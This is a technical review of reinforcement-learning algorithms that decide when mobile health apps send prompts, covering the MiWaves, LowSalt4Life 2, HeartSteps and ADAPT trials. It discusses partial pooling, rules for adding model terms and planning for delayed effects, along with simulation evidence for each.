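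The pilot could not show that personalisation made anyone more active. The average log step count was 4.47 in the half hour after a suggestion and 3.65 when the app sent none, but the learner chose when to send suggestions, so the moments with and without one may have differed in other ways. Participants also received only about one suggestion every five days. The pilot did not assign anyone to a fully pooled or separate model for comparison. Tomkins and colleagues fitted those models to data that IntelligentPooling had already collected, which tests how the models learn but not what would have happened if they had chosen when to send suggestions.

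### reBandit and the MiWaves trial

In *reBandit*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a partially pooled learner for MiWaves, an app for people aged 18 to 25 who regularly use cannabis. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes how the app asks participants twice a day about their sleep, cannabis use and other habits. After each check-in, the learner decides whether to send a prompt suggesting a way to change behaviour, such as planning an activity without cannabis.

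According to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the learner made decisions for 122 participants over 30 days each, between March and May 2024. The reward measures engagement from 0, for ignoring the app, to 3, for completing the check-in and reporting that they had used or thought about an idea from the app's messages. The team assumed that more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. The context has three yes-or-no variables: recent engagement, time of day and recent cannabis use. With all their interactions and a constant, these make eight features. The model uses action centring, so each participant has 24 weights of their own, whereas all Oralytics participants share one set of 15.

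Like the Oralytics model, reBandit's model is linear with normal priors and normal noise, so once the variances are set, the posterior has an exact formula. The hierarchical model in LowSalt4Life 2 has no such formula. Ghosh and colleagues kept the linear, normal form for reBandit because the algorithm had to update reliably without supervision, and because health scientists can inspect and criticise a linear model. In MiWaves, reBandit updates the posterior every day at 4 a.m. and the variances every Sunday.

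Ghosh and colleagues also claim that IntelligentPooling cannot run stably online, based on their failure to run its published code or reconstruct it from the documentation. This is a serious obstacle to reusing the software, but it does not show that the algorithm is unstable. Tomkins and colleagues reported stable operation in their pilot.

The team took reBandit's priors from SARA, an earlier study of an app that collected data on substance use. After removing people with too many gaps in their records, they had 42 participants. They used much the same method as the Oralytics team, except that they judged a weight's importance by its statistical significance and then narrowed the priors for interactions much further. The model could therefore include every interaction, but an interaction would need strong evidence to have much influence.

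The team was just as cautious about differences between people. It set the initial standard deviation of each random effect to 0.1 and the initial noise variance to 0.85. If those values had stayed fixed, a participant's own data would have had a weight of at most about 0.15 in the estimate of their average response to prompts, even after all 60 decision times. How far MiWaves could personalise prompts therefore depended largely on whether the data in the Sunday updates gave evidence that people differed.

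### How reBandit compared with full pooling

Before the trial, Ghosh and colleagues compared reBandit with a fully pooled linear model and with a rule that sent prompts at random half the time. They ran 500 simulated trials in each of 15 environments, with 120 participants per trial. The environments differed in how much prompts helped and how strongly participants habituated to them. The table gives the average total reward per person, out of a possible 180, for four of the environments.

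| Effect of prompts | Habituation | reBandit | Full pooling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
| Minimal | Strong, in everyone | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |
| High | None | 132.3 | 132.2 | 131.1 |
| High | Strong, in everyone | 121.2 | 121.2 | 115.4 |

Partial pooling's largest gain over full pooling in any environment was less than 0.8 points, or about 0.6%. In all six environments with strong habituation, the two learners performed almost equally well. Most of the benefit there came from using a learner at all, because both cut back on prompts that were tiring people out.

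The researchers attribute the small gaps to their simulated prompt effects and habituation, which made people more alike. They expect real participants to differ more, which would favour reBandit. That is possible, but the simulation may also exaggerate the differences, because the team deliberately overfitted each simulated participant's model to one person's short record and may have fitted noise.

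In further simulations for the deployed algorithm, Ghosh and colleagues found that mixed-effects models did better than fully pooled ones, both on average and among the lowest-scoring quarter of participants. When they compared the full set of interactions with simpler models, a model with a single average prompt effect scored best, as they expected, because the simulated effects did not depend on context. The larger models scored only slightly lower, so the team accepted the difference in case real responses were more complicated.

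The trial cannot show whether partial pooling is better, because it has no group with a fully pooled learner. Its registration, *An App to Reduce Cannabis Use Among Emerging Adults*, lists one experimental arm, in which the learner randomises each person between a message and no message. Researchers can use this design to estimate the short-term effect of prompts. *MiWaves*, the project page of the research centre d3center, describes the aim as testing feasibility and acceptability. The account of the deployed algorithm reports simulation results but does not estimate an effect on cannabis use.

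### A more flexible baseline

*RoME* (Huch, Golbus and colleagues, 2023) extends partial pooling in three ways. First, it lets participants' responses to prompts change over time by making each participant's weights the sum of a shared part, a personal part and a part for the current time in the trial. Tomkins and colleagues proposed extending IntelligentPooling in a similar way.

RoME also pulls the personal weights of similar participants towards each other, using a penalty proportional to ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² for every linked pair, where θᵢ and θⱼ are the two participants' weights. The links might connect people at the same school or with similar characteristics. This could help if the trial contains distinct groups, but the team has to decide who counts as similar. Tomkins and colleagues left such links out of IntelligentPooling because nobody yet knows a good way to measure similarity for health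 apps.

The third extension is to use any machine learning method to predict the reward, including complicated patterns in what people do without prompts. Call this prediction f(s, a). RoME turns each observed reward into a rough measurement of the prompt's benefit:

- f(s, 1) − f(s, 0) + (R − f(s, 1)) / π if the app sent a prompt
- f(s, 1) − f(s, 0) − (R − f(s, 0)) / (1 − π) if it did not.

Suppose f predicts 60 seconds of brushing without a prompt and 65 with one, the randomisation probability π is 0.5, and the participant brushes for 75 seconds after a prompt. The measured benefit is 5 + 10/0.5, or 25 seconds. Individual measurements like this are very noisy, though a better f reduces the noise, and their average is correct even when f is wrong because π is known exactly.

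This puts most of the flexibility in a complicated model that only predicts rewards, where mistakes do the least harm. The weights that determine the prompts still come from a linear model with an exact solution. However, the method is more complex to run, because the team has to fit f on different data from those it is used to correct, choose the strength of the penalties, and maintain weights for every participant and every time point. Huch and colleagues found that RoME outperformed other methods in a simulation and in two studies that used recorded data to estimate how it would have performed. Neither kind of test shows how reliably the method would run in a live trial.

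### What partial pooling costs

Personal weights make the calculation much larger. By the end of MiWaves, the learner had 2,928 weights to estimate jointly (24 for each of 122 participants), and their covariance matrix had about 8.6 million entries, compared with 225 in Oralytics. With standard methods, the time needed to invert such a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so doubling the number of participants makes this step take about eight times as long. IntelligentPooling's main matrix instead has a row and a column for every observation, so with MiWaves' 7,320 decision times it would have had about 54 million entries.

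Much of this computation is avoidable. In an appendix to the reBandit paper, Ghosh and colleagues derive the same posterior from 24 × 24 matrices, one for each participant and one for the population, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. A trial of this size is also small for modern computers, so matrix size is a weaker objection than the difficulty of estimating the variances.

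Early in a trial, the learner must estimate how much people differ using data from only a few of them. In the earlier example with τ = 0.5 and σ = 2, if five people have each supplied 16 observations, their averages should have a variance of 0.5, half from real differences and half from noise. With so few people, the observed variance has about a one in four chance of falling below 0.25, the amount expected from noise alone. The best estimate of the between-person variance is then zero, and the learner treats everyone as identical. A different unlucky sample could make it overestimate the differences and personalise too soon. With 122 people, either error would be much smaller.

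reBandit's low starting variance makes it lean towards full pooling during this period, which seems the safer error when each person has little data. But the variance update brings back a risk that the Oralytics team avoided. It has no exact formula, so the software searches for the best values step by step, and the search can fail or return an impossible answer. Ghosh and colleagues write the random-effects covariance as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, which keeps it valid during the search. They also check that the noise variance and the eigenvalues of the other key matrices are positive. These checks cover only the mathematics, and MiWaves still had crashes and misassignments during the trial.

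With partial pooling, unlike with separate models, one person's data can also affect another person's treatment. Suppose two participants have 16 observations each, with the same τ and σ as before, and the prior for the group average has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Tomkins and colleagues' formula for two people puts a weight of 0.625 on a participant's own average, 0.125 on the other person's, and the rest on the prior mean. If a faulty sensor raised the second person's average by 2, the first person's estimate would rise by 0.25. Under full pooling, each person's average would get a weight of one third, and the same fault would raise the estimate by 0.67.

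Partial pooling protects each participant better from other people's bad data than full pooling does, although those data can still distort the variance estimates that determine how much the model personalises for everyone. Sharing data also favours people who join late, because the algorithm has already learned from earlier participants. Since each person's prompts depend partly on what others did, the final analysis cannot treat participants as independent.

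## The case for letting the data decide how complex the model is

The Oralytics team chose a small model before its trial began, while the MiWaves team chose a large one and used narrow priors to hold its interactions close to zero. An interaction lets the effect of one variable depend on another, as when a prompt works better at weekends. Both teams had to pick their terms before they knew how much data each term would get. For LowSalt4Life 2, Gonzalez and colleagues instead fixed rules in advance for adding terms. At each update, the software counts the available data and adds an interaction only if there is enough to support it, so the model starts small and can grow during the trial. The rules stay the same throughout, as a preregistered trial requires.

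### The trial around the learner

LowSalt4Life 2 tested an app that helps people with high blood pressure find foods with less salt. In an eight-week pilot, *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)*, sodium intake fell more in the app group than in the control group on two measures, but the groups did not differ significantly on two other measures or in systolic blood pressure.

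The later trial enrolled 410 people, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LowSalt4Life*. The team randomly assigned half to the app alone and half to the app with prompts. In the prompt group, the phone used its location to detect arrivals at grocery stores and restaurants. For the first two months, the app sent a prompt on arrival with a fixed probability of 80%. The team then randomised the prompt group again. Half continued as before, and the other half, about 100 people, moved to the online learner.

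This gives the learner a randomised comparison group, which MiWaves did not have. But the trial's primary outcome is the change in systolic blood pressure over the first two months (Syfrah, 2022), before the learner had made any decisions. Only the exploratory measures from the last four months can show whether the learner helped.

The context has five main variables: the time of the week, the time of day, the weather, the participant's activity as detected by the phone (such as shopping or socialising), and whether they have opened the app in the past week. The phone collects all five without the participant having to answer any questions.

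The team considered measuring the reward by asking participants about their food choices, but decided that the questions would be a burden, many would go unanswered, and the answers might not match what people ate. The 30-minute window for opening the app is long enough to catch a response to the prompt but short enough to exclude most unrelated use.

This reward becomes less suitable as the trial goes on. Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app in the shop, and the learner would record that success as a failure. It might then send fewer prompts than it should. Gonzalez and colleagues accepted this because participants were probably also tiring of prompts by then.

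People may also stop using the app. James, Krein and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*, cite an estimate that about 71% of app users stop within about 90 days. If trial participants behaved similarly, the update at four months would include many recent decision times but few app openings, and a model of a yes-or-no outcome learns little when nearly every outcome is no.

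The software fits the model separately for each participant at both updates, so about 100 people mean about 200 fits of a slow model.

### Counting the coefficients

The learner models the probability p that the participant opens the app. Suppose for simplicity that all five context variables, X₁ to X₅, are yes-or-no variables, and let A be 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 otherwise. The largest model the rules allow for a single period is then

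log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁A + Σ β₂ⱼXⱼ + Σ β₃ⱼₖXⱼXₖ + A(Σ β₄ⱼXⱼ + Σ β₅ⱼₖXⱼXₖ).

The sums over j and k cover every pair of context variables, so five variables give 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The simple alternative keeps only the first three parts of the equation.

| Coefficients | Simple model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Context variables | 5 | 5 |
| Pairs of context variables | 0 | 10 |
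| Prompt × context variable | 0 | 5 |
| Prompt × pair | 0 | 10 |
| Total for one period | 7 | 32 |
| Total with adjustments for two later periods | 21 | 96 |

The totals in the last row are three times as large because the model can adjust every coefficient after day 56 and again after day 112. The effect of a prompt in the last two months, for example, is the sum of an initial coefficient and two adjustments. This lets the model represent people who gradually stop responding.

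Gonzalez and colleagues give totals of 6 and 50 for a similar example. The 6 leaves out the constant. The 50 leaves out both the constant and the prompt's own coefficient, and it includes 20 pairs where there are only 10, apparently by counting each pair twice. Correcting these errors changes the 50 to 32.

The real model can be much larger, because most of its context variables have more than two categories. If time of the week had three categories, past app use had two, and the other three variables had four each, the full model would have 138 coefficients for one period and 414 for all three periods.

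One person supplies 16 to 32 decisions in eight weeks, so even in the yes-or-no version, a full model fitted to that person alone would have at least as many unknowns as observations. The fixed 80% probability of a prompt also leaves only three to six decisions without one, and the model needs those to estimate what the person does unprompted.

Data from other participants help only a little at first. If recruitment was steady over the trial's three years, only about a dozen people would have joined the prompt group by the time its first member had been enrolled for two months. Together they would have supplied 100 to 200 decisions, 20 to 40 of them without a prompt.

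The simple model is much easier to fit, but with it the learner cannot choose between moments, which is what the team built it to do. The model's only coefficient for the effect of a prompt, β₁, is the same in every context, so prompts help everywhere if it is positive and nowhere if it is negative. Thompson sampling would therefore give one person the same randomisation probability in every shop and restaurant, at every hour, until the next update or the start of a new period. To vary that probability by context, the model needs at least some interactions between prompts and context.

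### Which terms the rules let in

The main rule sets a minimum cell size. To decide whether to include an interaction between prompts and weekends, for example, the software sorts past decisions into four cells: weekend with a prompt, weekend without one, weekday with a prompt and weekday without one. If any cell has fewer decisions than the minimum, the software leaves the interaction out. A second rule limits computing time by capping the number of interactions, even when the data could support more.

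Logistic regression can fail when some combination of conditions has very few observations. Suppose a participant has made only one weekend trip without a prompt and opened the app on that trip. Because the data contain no such trip on which the app stayed closed, an ordinary logistic regression with an interaction between weekend and prompt has no finite estimate.

The table shows how many decisions each kind of term would need for its smallest cell to contain four decisions on average. Four is an example minimum. The calculation assumes independent, evenly split yes-or-no context variables, an 80% chance of a prompt, and three decisions a week.

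| Term | Share of decisions in the smallest cell | Decisions needed | Weeks for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context variable | 1/2 | 8 | 3 |
| Pair of context variables | 1/4 | 16 | 5 |
| Prompt | 1/5 | 20 | 7 |
| Prompt × context variable | 1/10 | 40 | 13 |
| Prompt × pair | 1/20 | 80 | 27 |

One person's data would not support any interaction with prompts at the first update, or the largest interactions before the six-month trial ended. Real contexts are less evenly split, so the wait would be longer. The terms that matter most for personalisation are therefore among the last that one person's data can support, so the learner also needs other people's data.

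A minimum cell size reduces the risk of separation but does not remove it. If a participant opens the app on 20% of unprompted trips, there is a 41% chance that four such trips include no openings. With ten trips, the chance is still 11%. The learner therefore also uses priors that shrink interactions towards zero more strongly than main effects.

The software applies the rules in three rounds, first to all the data, then only to data from after participants' two-month updates, and finally only to data from after their four-month updates. Terms that pass in the later rounds become adjustments for those periods. When the first participant reaches two months, there is no later data yet, so the model has to assume that responses will stay as they were.

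Similar rules determine which personal parameters to include, but they never allow a personal version of an interaction between a prompt and a pair of context variables. With five yes-or-no context variables, this leaves at most 12 personal parameters for one period: a constant, the effect of a prompt, five context effects and five interactions between a prompt and a single context variable.

The rules for age and gender are more permissive. Age enters the model as soon as the data include two people of different ages, and its interaction with prompts enters once there are four. With only two people, the data can hardly separate an effect of age from any other difference between them. The interaction between age, gender and prompts requires four observations in at least one cell of a table that divides people by gender and by whether they are older than average. Any 13 observations will meet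 that condition, even if two of the four cells are empty. These rules offer little protection, so the model has to rely mostly on its priors.

Research on other uses of statistical models supports starting with a simple model. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) used simulations to compare the largest possible mixed-effects model with smaller ones chosen by a statistical test. Even when the data came from the largest model, a smaller one did better if the data contained little information about some of the ways people varied.

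However, when data are scarce, the choice of terms based on them can be unstable, especially if interactions are among the candidates. This warning comes from *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026), which concerns models that combine results from many studies. The paper also shows that leaving interactions out can be misleading. In one published analysis, an apparent trend over time may have come from an overlooked interaction between time and patients' average age.

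LowSalt4Life 2 avoids part of this instability because its cell counts depend on contexts and prompts, not on rewards, so a lucky run of app openings cannot bring a term into the model. But its rules don't measure how useful a term is. They can admit an interaction that has no effect because its contexts are common, or exclude an important one whose contexts are rare.

The LowSalt4Life 2 model also lacks the action centring that protects Oralytics and MiWaves from errors in the baseline. Leaving out a pair of context variables can therefore distort the estimated effect of prompts. This matters little during the first two months, when the probability of a prompt is 80% in every context, but more once the learner varies that probability.

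### Contexts with no data

The app always records whether it sent a prompt and whether the participant opened it, but some of the context may be missing, such as when the phone fails to report the weather. The team therefore added an "unknown" category to the variable. The model can then learn how people respond when the weather is unknown, without discarding the decision or guessing the temperature. Unknown values do not count towards the minimum cell size, so a mostly missing variable cannot easily add interactions to the model.

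After each update, the software lists every possible context in a table and gives each one a randomisation probability. With the numbers of categories assumed earlier, there would be 384 contexts, or 1,000 if every variable except past app use also had an "unknown" category. Most of them will not have occurred by the first update. The model can usually handle these, because it can predict the response on a cold weekend, for example, from what it has learned about cold days and about weekends. This fails only when an entire category is absent from the data.

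In the team's example, a trial that starts recruiting in summer may have no data from cold days when it first fits the model, but the app will need a probability for those days in winter. LowSalt4Life 2 enrolled its first participant in Michigan in mid-August 2022, so that person's first update would have fallen in October.

If the missing category is "unknown", the software fills the gap with the average of the probabilities for the categories it does have. If the missing category is a real one, such as "cold", the software either takes the same kind of average or copies the probability from the closest category. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for cool weather, 0.7 for mild and 0.5 for hot, with the rest of the context the same. Unknown weather would get 0.7, and cold weather would get 0.9 if the software copied it from cool.

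Copying makes sense for temperature, which has a natural order, but averaging is safer for shopping, socialising and exercising, which don't. Both methods guarantee that the app always has a probability to use, which a trial needs.

But copying a probability also copies confidence that the data do not justify. A Thompson sampling learner sends prompts with probability 0.9 in cool weather because the evidence there strongly favours them. With no evidence about cold weather, a probability closer to one half would reflect the uncertainty and produce more useful data. A mistake could also last for most of the winter, because each participant's probabilities stay in place for two months.

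### How the learner performed in simulations

Gonzalez and colleagues compared three learners in simulated trials. The simple learner has only main effects, the complicated learner always includes every term in the full model, and the adaptive learner follows the LowSalt4Life 2 rules. The simulations used enrolment patterns, decision times and contexts based on the real trial, but left out age and gender.

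The team measured regret against the best policy possible under the trial's cap of 0.95, which takes the better action 95% of the time and the other action 5%. If a participant would open the app with probability 0.6 after a prompt and 0.5 without one, the benchmark is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.595. Withholding the prompt then adds 0.095 to the regret, and sending it subtracts 0.005.

In one setting, prompts had the same effect in every context. The team drew this effect from a normal distribution with mean 0.4 on the log-odds scale, and an effect of that size multiplies the odds of opening the app by about 1.5. Pairs of context variables influenced how often people opened the app but not how they responded to prompts. The simple learner's model was therefore slightly wrong about the baseline, but its decisions depended on the effect of prompts, which it modeled correctly.

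In the other setting, a prompt's effect depended strongly on context. A prompt lowered the log-odds by about 0.4 on weekdays during the day for people who had not used the app recently. Weekends, nights and recent app use each raised the effect by about 0.5, so a prompt to a recent user on a weekend night raised the log-odds by about 1.1. The effect also fell by about 0.1 in each later period.

| Learner | Simulated trials per setting | Regret when the effect was constant | Regret when the effect depended on context |
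|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50 | Lowest | Much the highest |
| Adaptive | 50 | In between | Similar to complicated |
| Complicated | 5 | Highest | Similar to adaptive |

The differences were much smaller when the effect was constant. In these simulations, leaving out necessary terms did far more harm than including unnecessary ones. A team that does not know which setting is closer to reality therefore has good reason to choose the adaptive learner.

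The complicated learner had only five runs per setting because each took more than 14 days, even with parallel computing. Five runs are too few to detect a small difference between it and the adaptive learner, but enough to show that it was not far better. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that it would require too much computing for many trials.

That conclusion is stronger for testing a learner than for running one. A simulated trial performs all the updates of a three-year study in one run. If each run had about 200 updates, as the real trial would, a 14-day run would take a little under two hours per update. A live trial that updates each participant only twice could probably wait that long, although it would have to pay for the computing. But at that speed, a team could not run hundreds of simulated trials beforehand to look for faults, as the Oralytics and MiWaves teams did.

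The simulations are weaker evidence for the inclusion rules. The setting with varying effects exactly matched the complicated learner's model, and the team chose strong effects for three of the variables it already expected to matter. In both settings, the team also drew most of the remaining coefficients from distributions that became four times narrower with each level of interaction, which suits a learner whose priors assume that complex interactions are small. No comparison changed only the priors, so the results cannot separate the benefit of the rules from that of the priors. Regret is also a poor test of robustness, because it measures the quality of decisions rather than how often a fit fails.

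A fixed model of intermediate size would have been a harder comparison for the adaptive learner. Most of the simulated variation in prompt effects came from three context variables acting separately. Adding an interaction between prompts and each of the five yes-or-no variables to the simple model would capture this with 12 coefficients per period. The resulting model might have matched the adaptive learner without any rules for choosing terms.

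The simple learner's poor result also depends on prompts reducing app use in some contexts. In the second setting, the effect of a prompt, averaged over evenly split contexts, starts at about 0.35 and stays positive, so a learner with one coefficient for prompts will tend to send them everywhere. It then loses reward on weekdays, when a prompt could reduce the chance of opening the app from 50% to about 40%. If prompts helped more in some contexts than in others but never reduced app use, sending them as often as possible would be the best policy, and the simple learner would lose nothing.

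A prompt probably rarely makes someone less likely to open an app within half an hour. An unnecessary prompt is more likely to do harm later, by teaching people to ignore the next one. The LowSalt4Life 2 reward does not include that harm, and Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that future trials might reduce the reward each time the algorithm sends a prompt, as Oralytics does in some circumstances.

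## The case for planning for delayed effects

A contextual bandit is designed to maximise only the next reward, so even one with hundreds of coefficients ignores how a prompt affects later ones. Some research teams argue that this is the wrong simplification for a trial that lasts months. They want the algorithm to maximise the sum of rewards, even if that means holding back a prompt that would work now.

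### The next reward or the total

Suppose a prompt adds 10 points of reward if the app was silent at the previous decision time, but only 4 if it sent a prompt then. A bandit sends a prompt every time, since 4 points are better than none, and over ten decision times it earns 10 + 9 × 4 = 46 points. Sending a prompt every other time earns 5 × 10 = 50. Adding the previous prompt to the context does not solve the problem, because the bandit would correctly predict that another prompt adds only 4 points and would still send it.

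A planning learner compares the total rewards that follow each choice. It usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k decision times ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the best policy yields a discounted total of 52.6 points from now on for a rested participant and 47.4 for a tired one, who has just had a prompt. Prompting now leaves the participant tired at the next decision time, which reduces the discounted value of later rewards by 0.9 × (52.6 − 47.4), or about 4.7 points. Prompting a tired participant adds only 4 points of immediate reward, so the learner waits.

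If γ is 0.5, the future loss is only 3 points, and the learner sends the prompt, as a bandit would. Gazi and colleagues describe the planning horizon as roughly 1/(1 − γ) decision times, which is ten when γ is 0.9 and two when it is 0.5.

Delayed effects can also be good. If following a prompt helps form a habit, a bandit will undervalue prompts and may send too few.

### How HeartSteps estimates the future cost

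HeartSteps V2 adds an estimate of future cost to a Bayesian regression much like the one in Oralytics. Liao and colleagues summarise a participant's recent prompts in one number, the dosage. At each decision time, the software multiplies the dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the previous decision time. Separate messages to people who have been sitting still also count as suggestions. A suggestion at every decision time would push the dosage towards 20, and if all suggestions stopped, the dosage would take nearly three days to halve.

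The learner sends a suggestion with probability equal to the chance that its immediate benefit exceeds η(x), the estimated loss of future reward at dosage x. In the earlier example, where the benefit had a posterior mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of sending was 0.73 with no future loss. A loss of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.34.

To estimate η, the software builds a simplified model of the participant each night. The current regression supplies the average reward at each dosage, with and without a suggestion, across the contexts recorded so far. The participant's record supplies the chance that they will be available. The dosage follows the rule above, with a 20% chance of a message about sitting still between decision times if the learner sends no activity suggestion. The software then finds the best policy that depends only on dosage and availability by solving

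V(x, i) = max over a of { r(x, i, a) + γ E[V(x′, i′)] }.

Here i is 1 if the participant is available and 0 otherwise, a is the action, r is the average reward, and x′ and i′ are the dosage and availability at the next decision time. The future cost is the discounted difference between the value that follows silence and the value that follows a suggestion:

η(x) = γ ( E[V(x′, i′) | silence] − E[V(x′, i′) | suggestion] ).

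Finally, the software averages this result with an estimate from the first HeartSteps trial, giving the new result a weight of w.

The method adds no new weights to the regression, because dosage is already one of its features and changes by a known rule. But it assumes that contexts at different times are independent and that suggestions affect the future only through dosage. These assumptions cannot be exactly right, because the context includes yesterday's step count, which a successful suggestion would raise.

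The method also assumes that the suggestions themselves cause responses to fade. In the first HeartSteps trial, suggestions appeared to work less well when the recent dosage was high. But everyone's dosage started at zero and tended to rise over the first week or two, when the novelty of the app may also have been wearing off. If people lose interest with time regardless of dosage, there is no benefit to holding back suggestions.

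### What the HeartSteps simulations and pilot found

Liao and colleagues chose γ and w by running the learner on simulated participants, using three subsets of the data from the first trial. The best γ was 0.9 each time, even though the options included 0, which removes the term for delayed effects. The best w varied across the subsets (0.5, 0.75 and 0.1), so the simulations were little help in deciding how much to trust the nightly estimate.

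In tests on the remaining simulated participants, the learner earned more total reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of 37 people. The average gain was about 30 over 450 decision times, or 0.07 per decision time on the log-step scale. Some of the gain may have come from action centring, which the standard bandit lacked. The simulations replayed recorded contexts regardless of what the learner did, so the assumption that suggestions don't change the context held by design.

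Early pilot data showed that the algorithm's penalty for delayed effects responded too slowly. One participant's response to suggestions began to weaken around 10 July, but the probability of sending them did not start to fall until 16 July. For another participant, the estimated benefit of suggestions fell below zero, but the probability of sending them stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which Liao and colleagues considered too high for a three-month study. They were revising the algorithm in response.

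Gazi and colleagues report that, in the deployed versions, the team estimated the future value once, using data from all the first trial's participants, and the personal bandit added this estimate to the immediate reward. This is simpler and avoids a noisy nightly estimate, but it assumes that the later participants, who had raised blood pressure, tire of suggestions in the same way as the healthy adults in the first trial.

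### A causal graph for the ADAPT trial

Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, go further with a learner that plans across weeks. They designed it for ADAPT, a trial they planned to start in autumn 2026 with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients. Each patient will take part for about 36 weeks, and roughly half will get the learner. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, it decides whether to suggest some activity. Its reward is a weekly questionnaire score, from 1 to 7, that measures how the patient feels about being active.

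Twelve decisions therefore share one reward. The 12 suggestions can be sent or withheld in 4,096 ways, and one participant supplies at most about 35 weekly scores, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which suggestions helped. Gao and colleagues earlier proposed handling such bundles of decisions with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The graph identifies which parts of a participant's history can still affect the future, so the learner can ignore the rest. Gazi and colleagues show an early graph for HeartSteps in which each day's suggestions share one reward, the participant's commitment to being active that day.

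ADAPT's graph has two routes from a suggestion to later scores. On the beneficial route, a suggestion changes how many steps the person takes in the next four hours and how they expect to feel when next active, and these affect the score at the end of the week. On the harmful route, too many suggestions make people use the app less, wear the activity tracker less and skip surveys. They then find the app less useful, which weakens the beneficial route the following week. The graph assumes that only the questionnaire score and the app's perceived usefulness carry effects from one week to the next.

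This lets Liu and colleagues fit a separate linear model with 27 weights for each participant to predict the discounted sum of future scores after sending or withholding a suggestion. Nobody observes that sum, so the regression uses the learner's own estimates as targets. For the first 11 decisions in a week, the target is the estimated value of the next decision. For the twelfth, it is the weekly score plus γ times the estimated value of the following week. An error in one estimate can spread to others.

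The team tried two ways of giving the learner more frequent information. Reward shaping adds the change in the app's estimated usefulness to the weekly score, so signs of burden count sooner. Reward redistribution uses a second regression to divide each weekly reward among the 12 decisions, based on what happened after each one, such as how far the person walked.

### How the ADAPT learner did in simulation

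Liu and colleagues built simulated participants from 28 people in an earlier 12-week trial and ran 200 simulated trials in each of three environments. Compared with never sending suggestions, a near-ideal policy improved a person's total score over 36 weeks by 0.28 standard deviations in the weakest environment and by 0.48 and 0.81 in the other two. The team also included a rule that sent suggestions at random half the time.

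| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| Planning with γ = 0.9 | No detectable gain over random sending |
| Planning with γ = 0.5 | Worse than γ = 0.9 |
| γ = 0.9 with a separate weekly value | No better than γ = 0.9 alone |
| γ = 0.9 with shaping | No detectable gain over random sending |
| γ = 0.9 with shaping and redistribution | Better than random sending, clearly so only in the strongest environment |

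These results are discouraging for planning from one person's data. Even the best version changed its behaviour little on average, sending about 53% of possible morning suggestions and 47% of afternoon ones in the two stronger environments. It adapted more to some simulated participants, including one who responded better in the morning, for whom the probability of sending a morning suggestion reached about 0.71 by the end.

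The team created the weakest environment by strengthening the harmful route. Planning for burden should have mattered most there, but the best learner gained only a little over random sending. That learner did best when the team strengthened the beneficial route, which gave redistribution a clearer signal from the steps people took soon after a suggestion. No comparison included a contextual bandit with those steps as its reward, so the simulations do not show that planning was better than a good short-term rule.

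### When following advice changes later behaviour

HeartSteps' dosage rises by the same amount whether or not a participant follows a suggestion. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* separates the effect of receiving a recommendation from the effect of following it. For a single type of recommendation, its model is

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + c dₜ + wₜ.

Here xₜ is the person's capacity to engage on day t, uₜ is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, dₜ is 1 if the person follows it, and wₜ is random noise. The probability of following a recommendation is 1 / (1 + exp(−(xₜ + μ))), where μ reflects how easy the recommendation is to follow.

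Suppose μ is 0, receiving a recommendation lowers capacity by 0.5, and following it raises capacity by 0.8. If x is 2, the person follows the recommendation 88% of the time, and the recommendation raises the next day's capacity by about 0.2 on average. If x is −2, they follow it 12% of the time, and it lowers capacity by about 0.4 on average. The same recommendation can therefore build a habit in an engaged person and wear out someone who is struggling, a difference that a dosage variable cannot represent.

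The model needs less data because it has only four unknown numbers per person for one type of recommendation: a, b, c and μ. The paper proves that, with enough random exploration, the error in estimating them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T days. The proof assumes that the app observes capacity every day, which would be hard to achieve in many trials. Among the 28 people whose data were used for the ADAPT simulations, completion of the daily survey ranged from 8% to 99%.

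The paper's learner, UCB-BOLD, plans with this model and favours actions that could plausibly have high value. In simulations based on a trial to reduce sitting at work, its regret in the worst cases was between a third and a half of the next-best method's. But for some types of patient, simple rules or rules that considered only the next reward were good enough. The simulated patients also followed the model that UCB-BOLD assumes, which gave it an advantage it might not have with real people.

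### Whether a trial has enough data to plan

The main objection to full planning is that most trials cannot collect the data it needs. Gazi and colleagues warn that learning long-term values from a few noisy observations per person tends to produce highly variable estimates. A smaller γ reduces the variability but moves the algorithm back toward a bandit, which ignores delayed effects. Basic planning's poor results in the ADAPT simulations are consistent with this warning.

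Planning also adds assumptions that could be wrong. ADAPT's learner treats a missed weekly survey as a sign that the participant finds the app less useful, but not as direct evidence of how they feel about exercise. If people skip the survey because they have come to dread exercise, the learner will overestimate their scores in those weeks. Planning also gives the weekly update more parts that could fail, including separate estimates of the score, the app's usefulness and several noise variances.

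Liu and colleagues reply that the causal graph and the earlier trial leave less to learn. The graph fixes which variables can affect which, so the learner only has to estimate the strength of those effects, and the earlier trial supplies priors for them. The simulations give this some support, because the only learner that beat random sending also had an informative prior for dividing the weekly reward. The team had removed the earlier trial's estimates from the prior means for the long-term values, so the simulations did not test the full benefit of that trial's data. The real trial will use informative priors.

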